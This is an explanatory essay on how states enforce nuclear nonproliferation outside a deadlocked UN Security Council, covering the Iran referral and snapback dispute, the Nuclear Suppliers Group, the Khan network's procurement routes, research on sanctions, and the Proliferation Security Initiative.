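# Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation outside the UN Security Council, and what carries over to AI

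## The Security Council route and how it is blocked

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its main legal instrument is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Under that agreement, IAEA inspectors count the state's nuclear material and check that none is missing. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

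The IAEA can do little to a state that cheats beyond withdrawing its technical help and suspending the state's membership rights. For heavier penalties, the case has to go to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Some governments have acted on their own when the Council was deadlocked or when they thought its orders were too weak. They have refused to sell equipment, searched ships, blacklisted companies, cut a country off from banking and, in one case, wrecked its centrifuges. One of these measures, the export control, now also covers the advanced chips used to train AI models.

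### From an inspector's finding to UN sanctions

The formal route has six steps, and the voting rule changes along the way.

1. IAEA inspectors find something that the state cannot or will not explain, and the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit.
2. The Board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. A majority is enough, and nobody has a veto.
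3. The Board refers the case. A referral is a report by the Board to the Security Council that a state has broken its safeguards obligations. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but as an opinion piece, ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), points out, it has a good deal of discretion over when. A referral carries no penalty of its own.
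4. The Council can then adopt a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the chapter on threats to peace, which lets it order measures that every UN member must carry out. This takes nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. If one permanent member votes against, the resolution fails automatically, whatever the count on the other side, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains.
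5. The Council sets up a sanctions committee of its own fifteen members. The committee keeps the list of people and companies whose assets states must freeze, considers requests for exemptions and reports back to the Council.
6. A Panel of Experts, a group of specialists under a Council mandate, investigates breaches of the sanctions and reports them to the committee.

A veto can stop the process at step four, before there are any sanctions, and again at step six, because a panel's mandate runs out unless the Council renews it. Step five has no formal veto, but the Iran committee agrees its reports by consensus, so any of the fifteen members can delay the process.

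Iran has been through the whole sequence once. The Board referred it in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and, when Iran did not, adopted a series of sanctions resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Resolution 1737 (December 2006) created the sanctions committee, which diplomats still call the 1737 Committee, and Resolution 1929 (2010) provided for the Panel of Experts.

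### Snapback, and the quarrel over whether it happened

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The Council endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231, which suspended the earlier sanctions. Western negotiators worried that if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could veto any attempt to punish it, so the deal included a procedure called snapback. Any participant in the deal can notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council's president must then, within 30 days, put to the vote a resolution to *continue* the relief. If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically. Once the process starts, any permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and no other member can veto their return.

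France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) sent such a notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favour, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, with nine against and two abstentions, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. It needed nine in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. A week later Russia and China put forward their own draft to extend the relief, which failed by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The E3 say six sanctions resolutions came back into force at the end of September.

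Russia and China say that the UN sanctions on Iran never came back. Russia made the case at a Council meeting on 9 June 2026, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026). It argued that the E3 had no right to invoke snapback because they had broken the deal themselves, and that they had skipped the dispute procedure in Vienna, which had to come first. Russia concluded that the E3's letter did not count as a notification, that the vote of 19 September had no legal effect, and that resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, taking the Iranian file off the Council's agenda. It also accused the UN Secretariat of violating the Charter, in part by putting the committee's website back up. China added that the Council had never agreed on whether the E3 were entitled to act.

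The UK's ambassador replied before the 2025 vote that snapback requires only a notification by a participant of what "it believes constitutes significant non-performance". France adds that the Secretariat and the IAEA both treat the six resolutions as restored, and that Article 25 of the Charter obliges states to carry them out.

The E3 seem to have the better case on the wording of the trigger, which depends on one participant's belief. China's objection that there was no agreement is weak, because the procedure was designed to work without agreement. Russia's complaint about the Vienna procedure is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what had to happen before anyone could use the trigger. But neither side has to accept anyone's ruling on the matter, so both interpretations of the law persist.

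The result is a committee that most of its members recognise but China and Russia do not. *Iran* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, covers the committee's first nine months, in which it held no meetings. The committee received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none, and each time China and Russia wrote to say that they did not recognise the committee. The United States proposed an update to the sanctions list, and the UN's head of political affairs, Rosemary DiCarlo, proposed eight people for the Panel of Experts. The committee approved neither, apparently because China and Russia were opposed. They also objected to the committee's draft reports, so there was no report when the Council met in June to be briefed on it.

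### September 2026

The 2026 referral of Iran was based on a finding made more than a year earlier. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Board needed a second resolution to report Iran to the Council, and it put that off three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026.

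By then the main worry had shifted from the old traces to Iran's enriched uranium. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% purity, a short step from weapons grade, which is roughly 90%. By an IAEA yardstick, that is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. How much of it survived is unclear, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed plants. According to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation*, DiCarlo told the Council on 10 July 2026 that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of what is where, across all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities, and did not think it could restore that record.

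On 9 September the Board in Vienna voted to refer Iran by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, outvoting Russia, China and Niger. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's ambassador said that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible", and Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis".

On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft in the Security Council that would have extended the mandate of the Iran Panel of Experts by a year. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026).

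The same count had produced the opposite result on 9 June, when Russia asked for a vote on whether to hold that day's meeting. Eleven members voted in favour, two voted against and two abstained, and the meeting went ahead because the Charter exempts procedural questions from the veto. The same happened on 27 October, when Grossi came to brief the Council. So the Council can discuss Iran as often as nine members want to, but a veto can still block any new decision on matters of substance.

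The veto fell on the panel and not on the sanctions themselves because only the panel needed renewing. Its mandate was to end on 26 September, while the sanctions committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes. A veto blocks new resolutions, so it can end a body whose mandate is expiring but leaves existing measures in place. On the Western reading of the law, the asset freeze and the arms embargo continue indefinitely, and Britain, France or the United States could veto any resolution to lift them. Because each camp can block the other's resolutions, neither can undo what it dislikes.

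The Russian and Chinese veto on 17 September did less practical damage than the speeches suggested. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, warned that the Council "loses its principal source of impartial, evidence-based reporting" on violations. But The National had reported on 10 September that the committee had no chair and that nobody had reconstituted the panel. The Secretary-General had proposed members, but the committee had never approved them. The veto therefore blocked the mandate of a panel that had no members, and the Council lost the chance of filling it later. Russia's March 2024 veto, which ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea, did more damage because it shut down a panel with serving members.

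After the vote, France suggested that governments might set up a team outside the UN to monitor the Iran sanctions, as they did for North Korea, and the United States has since announced a plan for one, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that, inside the UN, the United States said it would concentrate on getting the committee a chair and updating its list of names. That effort seems unlikely to get far, because Russia and China sit on the committee and deny that it exists.

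Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). It probably was futile as a way to get new UN sanctions. On 18 November Grossi said that Iran had still not provided information about its declared material or access to it, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). But Vaez also said that some governments saw the referral as a way to add legal pressure to the economic and naval pressure already on Iran. A formal finding by an international body helps a government that already intends to act persuade others to join it.

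### Acting without the Council, and acting beyond it

The purchase of a vacuum pump illustrates the terms used for such action. Uranium-enrichment plants and chip factories both need vacuum pumps, so the pump is a dual-use good, meaning it has both civilian and weapons uses. A government that requires the manufacturer to get a licence before shipping the pump abroad is applying an export control. If the buyer turns out to be a front company for a weapons programme, a government can designate it, which means putting it on a sanctions list, freezing its assets and barring dealings with it.

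Primary sanctions bind people and companies within the sanctioning state's jurisdiction, so an American bank may not handle the payment for the pump. Secondary sanctions penalize foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, even if the deal has no link to the sanctioning state. A bank in a third country that handles the payment could lose its access to the American market. If the pump is already at sea, a navy or a port authority can still try interdiction, which means stopping, searching or seizing a shipment in transit.

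Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to refuse support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such attempts, and to keep effective controls, including export controls, over the materials involved. The resolution does not depend on a finding against any particular country, so it remains in force despite the deadlock over Iran.

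Only some enforcement measures outside the Security Council are substitutes for a blocked Council. After a veto ended the UN's panel on North Korea, for example, a group of states took over its work through a monitoring team. More often, the Council did act, and some states then went further than it required. Resolution 1929 tightened the restrictions on Iran in 2010 without banning purchases of Iranian oil, which the European Union banned on its own authority two years later. Other measures partly carry out a resolution and partly go beyond it.

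The difference affects how much persuading a government has to do. A government that exceeds a resolution can cite a judgement that Russia and China voted for, and needs to persuade its partners only of the additional measures. It also invites the complaint that the resolution was a compromise and that it is now taking more than the other side agreed to. A government that replaces the Council has no such judgement to cite and must convince its partners of the whole case. Since 2025, governments have disagreed about how to classify sanctions on Iran. When Britain freezes an Iranian company's assets under the restored list, it says it is carrying out a Council decision, while Russia considers the freeze unilateral.

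Whatever their standing with the Council, the measures can do five things. They can report breaches, so that banks, shippers and other governments know whom to avoid. They can deny supply, so that nobody sells equipment such as pumps for an enrichment plant. They can stop goods that have already been sold, and they can cut off the money that pays for them. Once the equipment is installed and running, the only option left is to damage it.

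## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the denial of technology

Refusing to sell a country nuclear equipment is the oldest of these measures, and the NPT already requires a narrow version of it. Under Article III.2, members may not supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a list of equipment and on terms of sale. The list became known as the Trigger List because exporting anything on it triggers the safeguards requirement. According to the committee's history in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), the members wanted to do this "on a basis of fair commercial competition". Without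 common terms, a government that insisted on inspections could lose contracts to one that didn't.

### From India's test to two lists

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and India had never joined the NPT. The following year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to tighten their terms of sale. France was also outside the NPT at the time, so a committee set up to interpret the treaty was poorly suited to getting its agreement. The London group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), published its guidelines in 1978 in IAEA circular INFCIRC/254. According to the group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), it "was not active" between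 1978 and 1991.

The group became active again after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq, which belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections, had a secret weapons programme built on dual-use goods. The group's guidelines covered finished nuclear equipment, so Iraq had bought general industrial machinery and used it to make the equipment itself. In 1987 it also acquired a stake in H+H Metalform, a German maker of flow-forming machines, which press metal into the thin, strong tubes that missiles and gas centrifuges need. (A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed.) A German court later found senior company officials guilty of breaking export laws, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. Iraq therefore got some of its equipment because the guidelines didn't cover it, and some because a member state failed to enforce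 its export laws.

At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the group adopted a second set of guidelines, with its own list, for dual-use goods. It also closed a gap in the original terms, which had let a country buy a reactor under inspection while running another without inspection. Members would now require full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all of a country's nuclear activities, before selling it anything on the Trigger List.

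### How a denial works

Suppose a German firm receives an order for vacuum pumps from a trading company abroad. The firm first checks the pumps against the two lists. The Trigger List covers things made for nuclear use, and some of its entries are only examples, so officials can apply it to equipment it does not name. The Dual-Use List covers only what it specifies. Its entries have technical thresholds, and its drafters kept the entries narrow so that ordinary industry could go on trading. A pump that falls just short of the threshold is not on the list.

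If the pump is on the list, the firm needs a licence from the German government. The NSG takes no part in the decision and has no mechanism for limiting supply. German officials consider the buyer, the stated use and the risk that the goods will end up somewhere else. For an item on the Trigger List, they would also want formal assurances from the buyer's government, including a promise not to use it for explosives. Meeting all these conditions does not guarantee a sale. Under a provision added to the guidelines in 1994, governments should approve a Trigger List export only if they are satisfied that it will not contribute to proliferation, because a country can be a treaty member in good standing and still be cheating, as Iraq had been.

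If the pump is not on either list, officials can still block its export under a catch-all clause, which the group adopted in 2004. The clause lets a government control any nuclear-related item that is, or may be, intended for a weapons programme. This stops buyers from evading controls simply by ordering goods just below the threshold, but only if somebody knows or suspects what the pump is for. That requires intelligence about the buyer, whereas a customs officer can enforce a list with a data sheet.

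If Germany refuses the licence, it notifies the other members. If the buyer then tries a manufacturer in Italy, the Italian government must consult Germany before it approves the sale. This is called the no-undercut rule, although Italy does not have to agree with Germany, and the guidelines are not legally binding. The rule still addresses the commercial problem that worried the suppliers in Vienna. Without the notice, the German firm would lose the order and the buyer would get its pumps anyway. The notice ensures that Italy knows about the refusal and has to explain itself to an ally before taking the business.

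All 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group must agree before it can change its guidelines, add an item to a control list or admit a new member, but any member can refuse a sale without the others' agreement.

### How the Khan network got round the lists

The procedure depends on the exporting state having a list and applying it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, made use of states that did neither. He had worked in the Dutch centrifuge industry in the 1970s and taken designs home, but Pakistan still needed parts and instruments from Western firms.

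At first Pakistan bought mainly through middlemen, which in the late 1970s were trading companies in Dubai, Sharjah and Kuwait. A journalist who followed the trade at the time describes one of them, Khalid Jassim General Trading in Dubai, in an article for the Washington Institute. The company had received Canadian inverters, which control the electric current that drives a centrifuge. When he visited its offices, he noticed a large package of infrared thermometers from New Jersey, supposedly bound for a cement factory in Sharjah. He later learned that such thermometers would be ideal for measuring the temperature of a spinning centrifuge without touching it. An official in the exporting country who saw only a cement factory's order for thermometers had little reason to refuse it.

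Khan later became a seller. He supplied Iran with centrifuges, designs, components and an address book of suppliers, and he also sold centrifuge technology to North Korea and Libya. For Libya, his network also manufactured parts to order. A factory in Malaysia, a state outside the NSG, machined centrifuge components and shipped them through Dubai. This avoided controls on both the factory's supplies and its finished components. The metal and machine tools entering Malaysia looked like supplies for an ordinary engineering firm. The Trigger List covers finished components like these, but Malaysia did not apply it. The arrangement was exposed in October 2003, when Western authorities seized a consignment of the parts from a ship called the BBC China.

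The group adopted its catch-all clause in 2004. The Security Council passed Resolution 1540 the same year, which also binds states outside the group. The United Arab Emirates declared in January 2022 that it would follow the NSG guidelines, but nobody in the group verifies such declarations. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions*, an investigation based on open sources, describes a network of middlemen in Pakistan and the Emirates that continues to buy sensitive goods for Pakistan's nuclear programme despite American restrictions.

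### How much denial achieves

The most direct attack on supply controls comes from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) examines how much centrifuge programmes needed foreign help. Kemp studied the history of 21 programmes and the technical demands of the centrifuge, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and used formerly secret American and British government studies.

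Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He attributes this to the basic centrifuge being a 1960s design, while workshops everywhere have kept improving. In his view, technology was once a barrier, but that barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. If he is right, this happened at about the time the NSG was publishing its first guidelines, and well before it had a dual-use list.

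Kemp would keep the controls. He thinks they still hold back more advanced centrifuges and routes to the bomb that do not use centrifuges. They can also hinder a state that runs its research programme badly. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he gives Libya, and possibly Iraq, as examples of states held back by their own institutions.

Kemp's evidence is better on what states can do than on what weapons programmes have done. The countries he counts as successful include Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries and never built a bomb. Several of the programmes that caused the most alarm relied heavily on foreign supply. Iran and Libya both bought from Khan, and presumably neither would have paid him if building a centrifuge alone had been just as quick. But Libya is also a difficult case for defenders of export controls, because it lacked more than supply. It had money, designs and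 a supplier willing to sell it a whole plant, and it still did not get an enrichment programme working.

A control that cannot stop a programme might still slow it down. Lisa Langdon Koch, a political scientist, studied why some programmes take longer than others in her dissertation, *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2014). In a 2019 article, *Frustration and Delay*, she argued that supply controls have their effect by slowing programmes down. In the pump example, a buyer who is refused must find another seller, set up a new front company or learn to make the pump, and each of these takes time and can go wrong. Delay is useful if governments use the time for diplomacy, or if the leader who wanted the bomb leaves office. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe how long the same programme would have taken with free access to the market. Any estimate therefore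 rests on a comparison with other countries, which also differed in money, skill and urgency.

Nicholas Miller, also a political scientist, studied the denial of aid rather than technology. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that cut off American aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology without adequate safeguards. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel.) The best known of these laws are the Symington and Glenn amendments. They have a poor record against programmes already under way. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 but restored it a few years later, when it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons.

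Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record is misleading because it omits the governments that were deterred by the threat of sanctions. Leaders consider sanctions before starting a weapons programme. If their country depends on the United States for trade or protection, the threat may be enough to stop them, and no sanctions are imposed. The leaders who go ahead are those with little to lose. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen drop the idea for fear of sanctions, while five isolated ones proceed and continue even after being sanctioned. A study of imposed sanctions would find five cases and no successes, although the threat had deterred fifteen of the twenty governments.

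Those numbers are invented, but Miller tested the idea on real data. He statistically analysed countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, compiled a data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the weapons programmes of South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on American protection. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop existing programmes but have deterred states from starting new ones, and that only "insulated, inward-looking regimes" have pursued nuclear weapons.

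The timing alone is weak evidence, because the NSG guidelines appeared within a couple of years of the American laws and could have had the same effect. The difference between dependent and isolated states is better evidence, because the guidelines applied to both. But a state that depends on American protection also has less need of a bomb, and it is hard to tell whether such a state held back because it feared losing that protection or because it felt secure with it. Miller's argument seems right about the bias in the older studies, but it is less certain how much of the restraint was due to the threat of sanctions.

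According to *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the threat of sanctions deters a government only if it believes it can avoid them by holding back. It has less reason to hold back if sanctions will come or stay regardless. The United States weakened that belief in 2018, when it reimposed sanctions on Iran while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the 2015 deal.

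Kemp and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest. Kemp wants policy to focus again on states' motives, and the sanctions Miller describes also act on motives. Neither gives much reason to think that refusing to sell parts will, by itself, stop a determined government.

### India, Pakistan and the charge of a cartel

In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from the full-scope safeguards rule. The group had been formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and India had tested again in 1998 and was still outside the NPT. The United States wanted civil nuclear trade with India and pressed the other members to agree. A first meeting that August had ended without a decision, with Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland among the doubters, according to the Fandom wiki entry *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. None of them blocked the exemption in September, though any one of them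 could have.

The argument for the exemption is that India made concessions in return. It separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, promised to continue its moratorium on testing and tightened its export controls. Members of the group may sell only to the safeguarded civilian facilities. But uranium is interchangeable. If India can import fuel for its power stations, it can keep more of its own uranium for weapons, and inspectors at the power stations would see nothing wrong. The exemption also gave India, which had refused to join the NPT, most of the trade that was meant to be a reward for joining. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that the exemption broke the link between the group's terms of supply and the treaty.

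China has kept selling reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT and has no exemption. It had begun building reactors at Chashma before it joined the NSG in May 2004, and it has argued that the earlier agreement covers later ones. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so they are not an obvious source of bomb material. But the 1992 rule requires safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, and it means little if an old agreement can cover new reactors indefinitely. In May 2010, when the later sales were already controversial, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the country's export controls as "stringent" (*Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2010). The other members could object, but the group has no penalty to impose, and the United States was badly placed to complain after helping India win its exemption in 2008.

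Countries outside the group complain more generally that a club of suppliers wrote the rules for everyone else's nuclear industry in private. The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. South Africa belongs to the group, and its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, hosted the 2025 plenary, the annual meeting of all members. He said in his speech there (*Minister Ronald Lamola*) that states exercising their right to this technology were "not seeking a favour".

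The group replies that it keeps its meetings confidential so that members can speak frankly, that it publishes the resulting rules, and that few NPT members have ever been refused anything on the lists. According to the IAEA circular, almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is a good answer to the charge that the group is a cartel in the economist's sense, holding back supply to raise prices. The group also includes Argentina, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Mexico and South Africa, so it is not simply a list of rich countries. But outsiders have to take the claim about refusals largely on trust, because the refusal notices are confidential. They also still have no vote on the rules, which was the original complaint.

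### What 48 vetoes allow

Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and the United States all belong to the NSG, and each can block any decision. The 2025 plenary in Cape Town, the most recent in the group's May 2026 account of itself, shows some of what members can still agree on. They finished revising their guidance on transfers of know-how and on company compliance programmes, held a seminar for African states, and amended the Dual-Use List. Slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) showed at an NPT conference in New York give one change from that meeting, which lowered the range of outlet temperatures covered by the entry on turboexpanders (turbines that cool gas) and added helium to the entry.

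For comparison, the group agreed 54 amendments in the review it completed in 2013, but that was a three-year overhaul, so the gap overstates the slowdown. Technical work continues at a modest pace. In 2024 the members also finished a five-year review of the rules on selling enrichment technology and decided to change nothing, according to *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026).

The group agrees less often on political matters. The latest joint language on North Korea in the group's account dates from the 2019 plenary. Tropepi, an Argentine ambassador speaking for the chair, described the 2023 to 2025 plenaries without naming any country of concern. The group has also admitted no new members since Serbia in April 2013. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it has turned down India and Pakistan because they are not in the NPT. The group's own criteria,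 however, make treaty membership a factor to consider, not a strict requirement. Serbia joined before Russia's first attack on Ukraine, so the quarrel with Russia cannot be the whole reason the group has admitted no one since.

The deadlock does less harm here than in the Security Council, because the group's everyday work does not need a collective decision. Germany can refuse a licence, notify the others and invoke its catch-all clause without asking Russia, but it cannot make Russia refuse as well. For example, Russia disputes the return of the Council resolutions that prohibit most sales to Iran of goods on the NSG lists, so it does not share the Western members' view that refusing those sales is a legal duty. If Germany turns down an Iranian buyer and the buyer goes to a Russian firm, the no-undercut rule calls only for Moscow to consult Berlin before approving the sale.

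This matters because the group's earlier successes may have depended on the two superpowers cooperating. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that supply denial worked when the United States and the Soviet Union kept other suppliers from competing for customers, and that those conditions may be eroding. Denial fails if even one supplier is willing to sell to a determined buyer. Western governments that want tighter controls than Russia will accept can adopt them at home or agree on them with a smaller set of partners, as some have done for the equipment used to make advanced chips. Such controls bind only the states that adopt them, so goods from other states will still be shipped by sea.

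## The Proliferation Security Initiative and the seizure of cargo

In December 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on a tip from American intelligence, stopped the freighter So San on the high seas. Under bags of cement the boarding party found 15 Scud ballistic missiles, 15 warheads and propellant chemicals, which North Korea had sold to Yemen. No law forbade the sale, so Spain and the United States had no grounds for keeping the cargo. They let the ship go, and it delivered the missiles. According to *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, a briefing for the US Congress (Nikitin, 2018), Yemen reportedly promised Washington that it would not pass the missiles on or buy more from North Korea.

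The Spanish navy had a legal reason to board the ship. Dunne (2013), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, writes that its North Korean owners had registered it in Cambodia but that it was flying no flag. Nikitin describes it as a North Korean ship whose name did not appear in North Korea's register. On either account the Spanish could treat it as stateless, and any navy may board a stateless ship. Dunne, who used to run counter-proliferation policy at the UK's customs service, doubts that this justified the search. The purpose of boarding a stateless ship is to find out its nationality, which does not require searching under its cargo of cement.

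President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Krakow on 31 May 2003. Most accounts treat the So San as the reason for the initiative, but it would not have changed the outcome of the So San case. Dunne argues that a lawful seizure became possible only after the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and 2009. Even then, Cambodia would have needed to write those sanctions into its own law.

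### What the states agreed to

The United States and ten allies agreed on a short text, the Statement of Interdiction Principles, in Paris on 4 September 2003. A state that endorses it makes four commitments:

- to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related goods to or from countries and groups "of proliferation concern"
- to exchange information about such shipments quickly and keep it confidential
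- to strengthen its own laws, and international law where it can
- to take certain specific actions, such as searching its own ships, seriously considering requests from others to search them, and turning away suspect aircraft

States that endorse the Statement of Interdiction Principles promise only what they are "able and willing" to do within existing law. The Statement therefore creates no new legal powers, and endorsing it does not let a state's customs officers open any container they could not already open.

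The Proliferation Security Initiative has no secretariat, no budget of its own and no list of targets. Twenty-one states, including Russia, have sat on an Operational Experts Group that plans exercises and meetings. When one government wants a shipment stopped, it contacts another through the usual intelligence, diplomatic or police channels and explains what it knows about the cargo and the buyer. The second government decides whether the suspicion is reasonable, a term the endorsing states have never defined. Dunne notes that in several of these states the customs service must pay for holding a shipment that turns out to be lawful, which makes officials reluctant to act on a tip.

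### Whose consent a search needs

Most interdictions happen in port, where the port state can act without anyone else's consent if it has a suitable law. Suppose a container of vacuum pumps bound for an enrichment plant changes ships at the port. If the port state's law covers goods in transit and includes a catch-all clause for goods meant for weapons programmes, customs can open the container and keep the pumps. If the law covers only the country's own exports, customs may have to let the container go. This is why Dunne thinks national law matters more to the initiative than warships.

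A state is sovereign in its territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. Foreign ships still have a right of innocent passage, which means they may cross as long as they do not threaten the state's peace, order or security. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists 12 activities that make a passage non-innocent, and carrying weapons parts is not among them. Most states conclude that they may not board a ship that is only passing through. Some believe that a coastal state can pass a law allowing such boardings. The disagreement matters less when the ship is heading for one of that state's own ports, because customs officers can wait for it to dock.

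On the high seas, only a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, has authority over it. A foreign navy may board without that country's consent if it has good reason to suspect slave trading, piracy or unauthorised broadcasting, or if the ship has no nationality. Carrying missiles is not one of these grounds for boarding. A 2005 protocol to a treaty on maritime crime made transporting such weapons an offence and set up a boarding procedure, but the flag state must still agree, and the protocol binds only the states that have joined it.

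The Security Council has not removed the need for a flag state's consent to board its ships. In 2004 the United States and Britain wanted a resolution authorising states to board suspect ships. The United States dropped the boarding clause from what became Resolution 1540 after China threatened a veto, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a critical assessment from 2007. Resolution 1929 on Iran later provided for inspections on the high seas, but only with the flag state's consent.

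Getting that consent takes time, while the ship keeps moving. Many shipowners register their vessels in a foreign country, under what is called a flag of convenience, to save on taxes and wages or to escape regulation. The country whose permission the navy needs may therefore have little to do with the ship. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have the largest registers by tonnage, and in 2004 all three signed agreements with the United States on boarding their ships. Croatia, Cyprus and Belize followed in 2005, Malta and Mongolia in 2007, the Bahamas in 2008, and Antigua and Barbuda and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2010.

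Under a typical agreement, the flag state has two hours to refuse a request to board. In four of the first seven agreements, silence for two or four hours counts as permission. Permission to board does not necessarily include permission to seize the cargo. Cambodia has endorsed the Statement but is not among the eleven states with such agreements, so they would not have covered the So San under its Cambodian registration.

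It is unclear how useful these agreements have been. Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Results Obscure* reports that an American official refused to say in 2006 whether anyone had used them to intercept weapons cargo. Seven years later, Dunne found no public record of boardings under them. A government can also avoid them by using its own ships and planes. Nikitin gives the example of a Pakistani military transport plane that collected missiles from North Korea in summer 2002. The initiative applies only to commercial transport, so it would have given no one a basis for stopping that plane.

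The rules for aircraft give more power to the country underneath. A state has full sovereignty over the air above its land and territorial waters, so it can refuse to let a suspect plane cross, or let it cross only if it lands for inspection. Scheduled airline services have wider rights to fly over, but the state can still require them to land. In international airspace, there is no legal basis for interdiction under the initiative. Forcing down a plane that ignores an order to land is difficult, because international rules forbid endangering the lives of those on board. A flight is therefore easiest to stop before take-off, when the airline or government is still asking for permission to cross.

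### The BBC China

The initiative's best-known success is the seizure of the Khan network's centrifuge parts in October 2003. The BBC China, a German-owned ship, was carrying them to Libya through the Suez Canal. The United States, Britain, Germany and Italy worked together to intercept them. At their request, the owners diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where the authorities searched it and unloaded the parts. No navy had to board it at sea, because the owners cooperated and Italy could act under its own law once the ship was in port.

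Robert Joseph, then the State Department's senior arms control official, presented the seizure as an achievement of the initiative in 2006. John Wolf, who had been assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, said it was a separate operation, and officials from other participating governments agreed. According to the accounts Nikitin cites, the seizure was part of an intelligence operation against the Khan network and was timed to push Libya towards giving up its weapons programmes.

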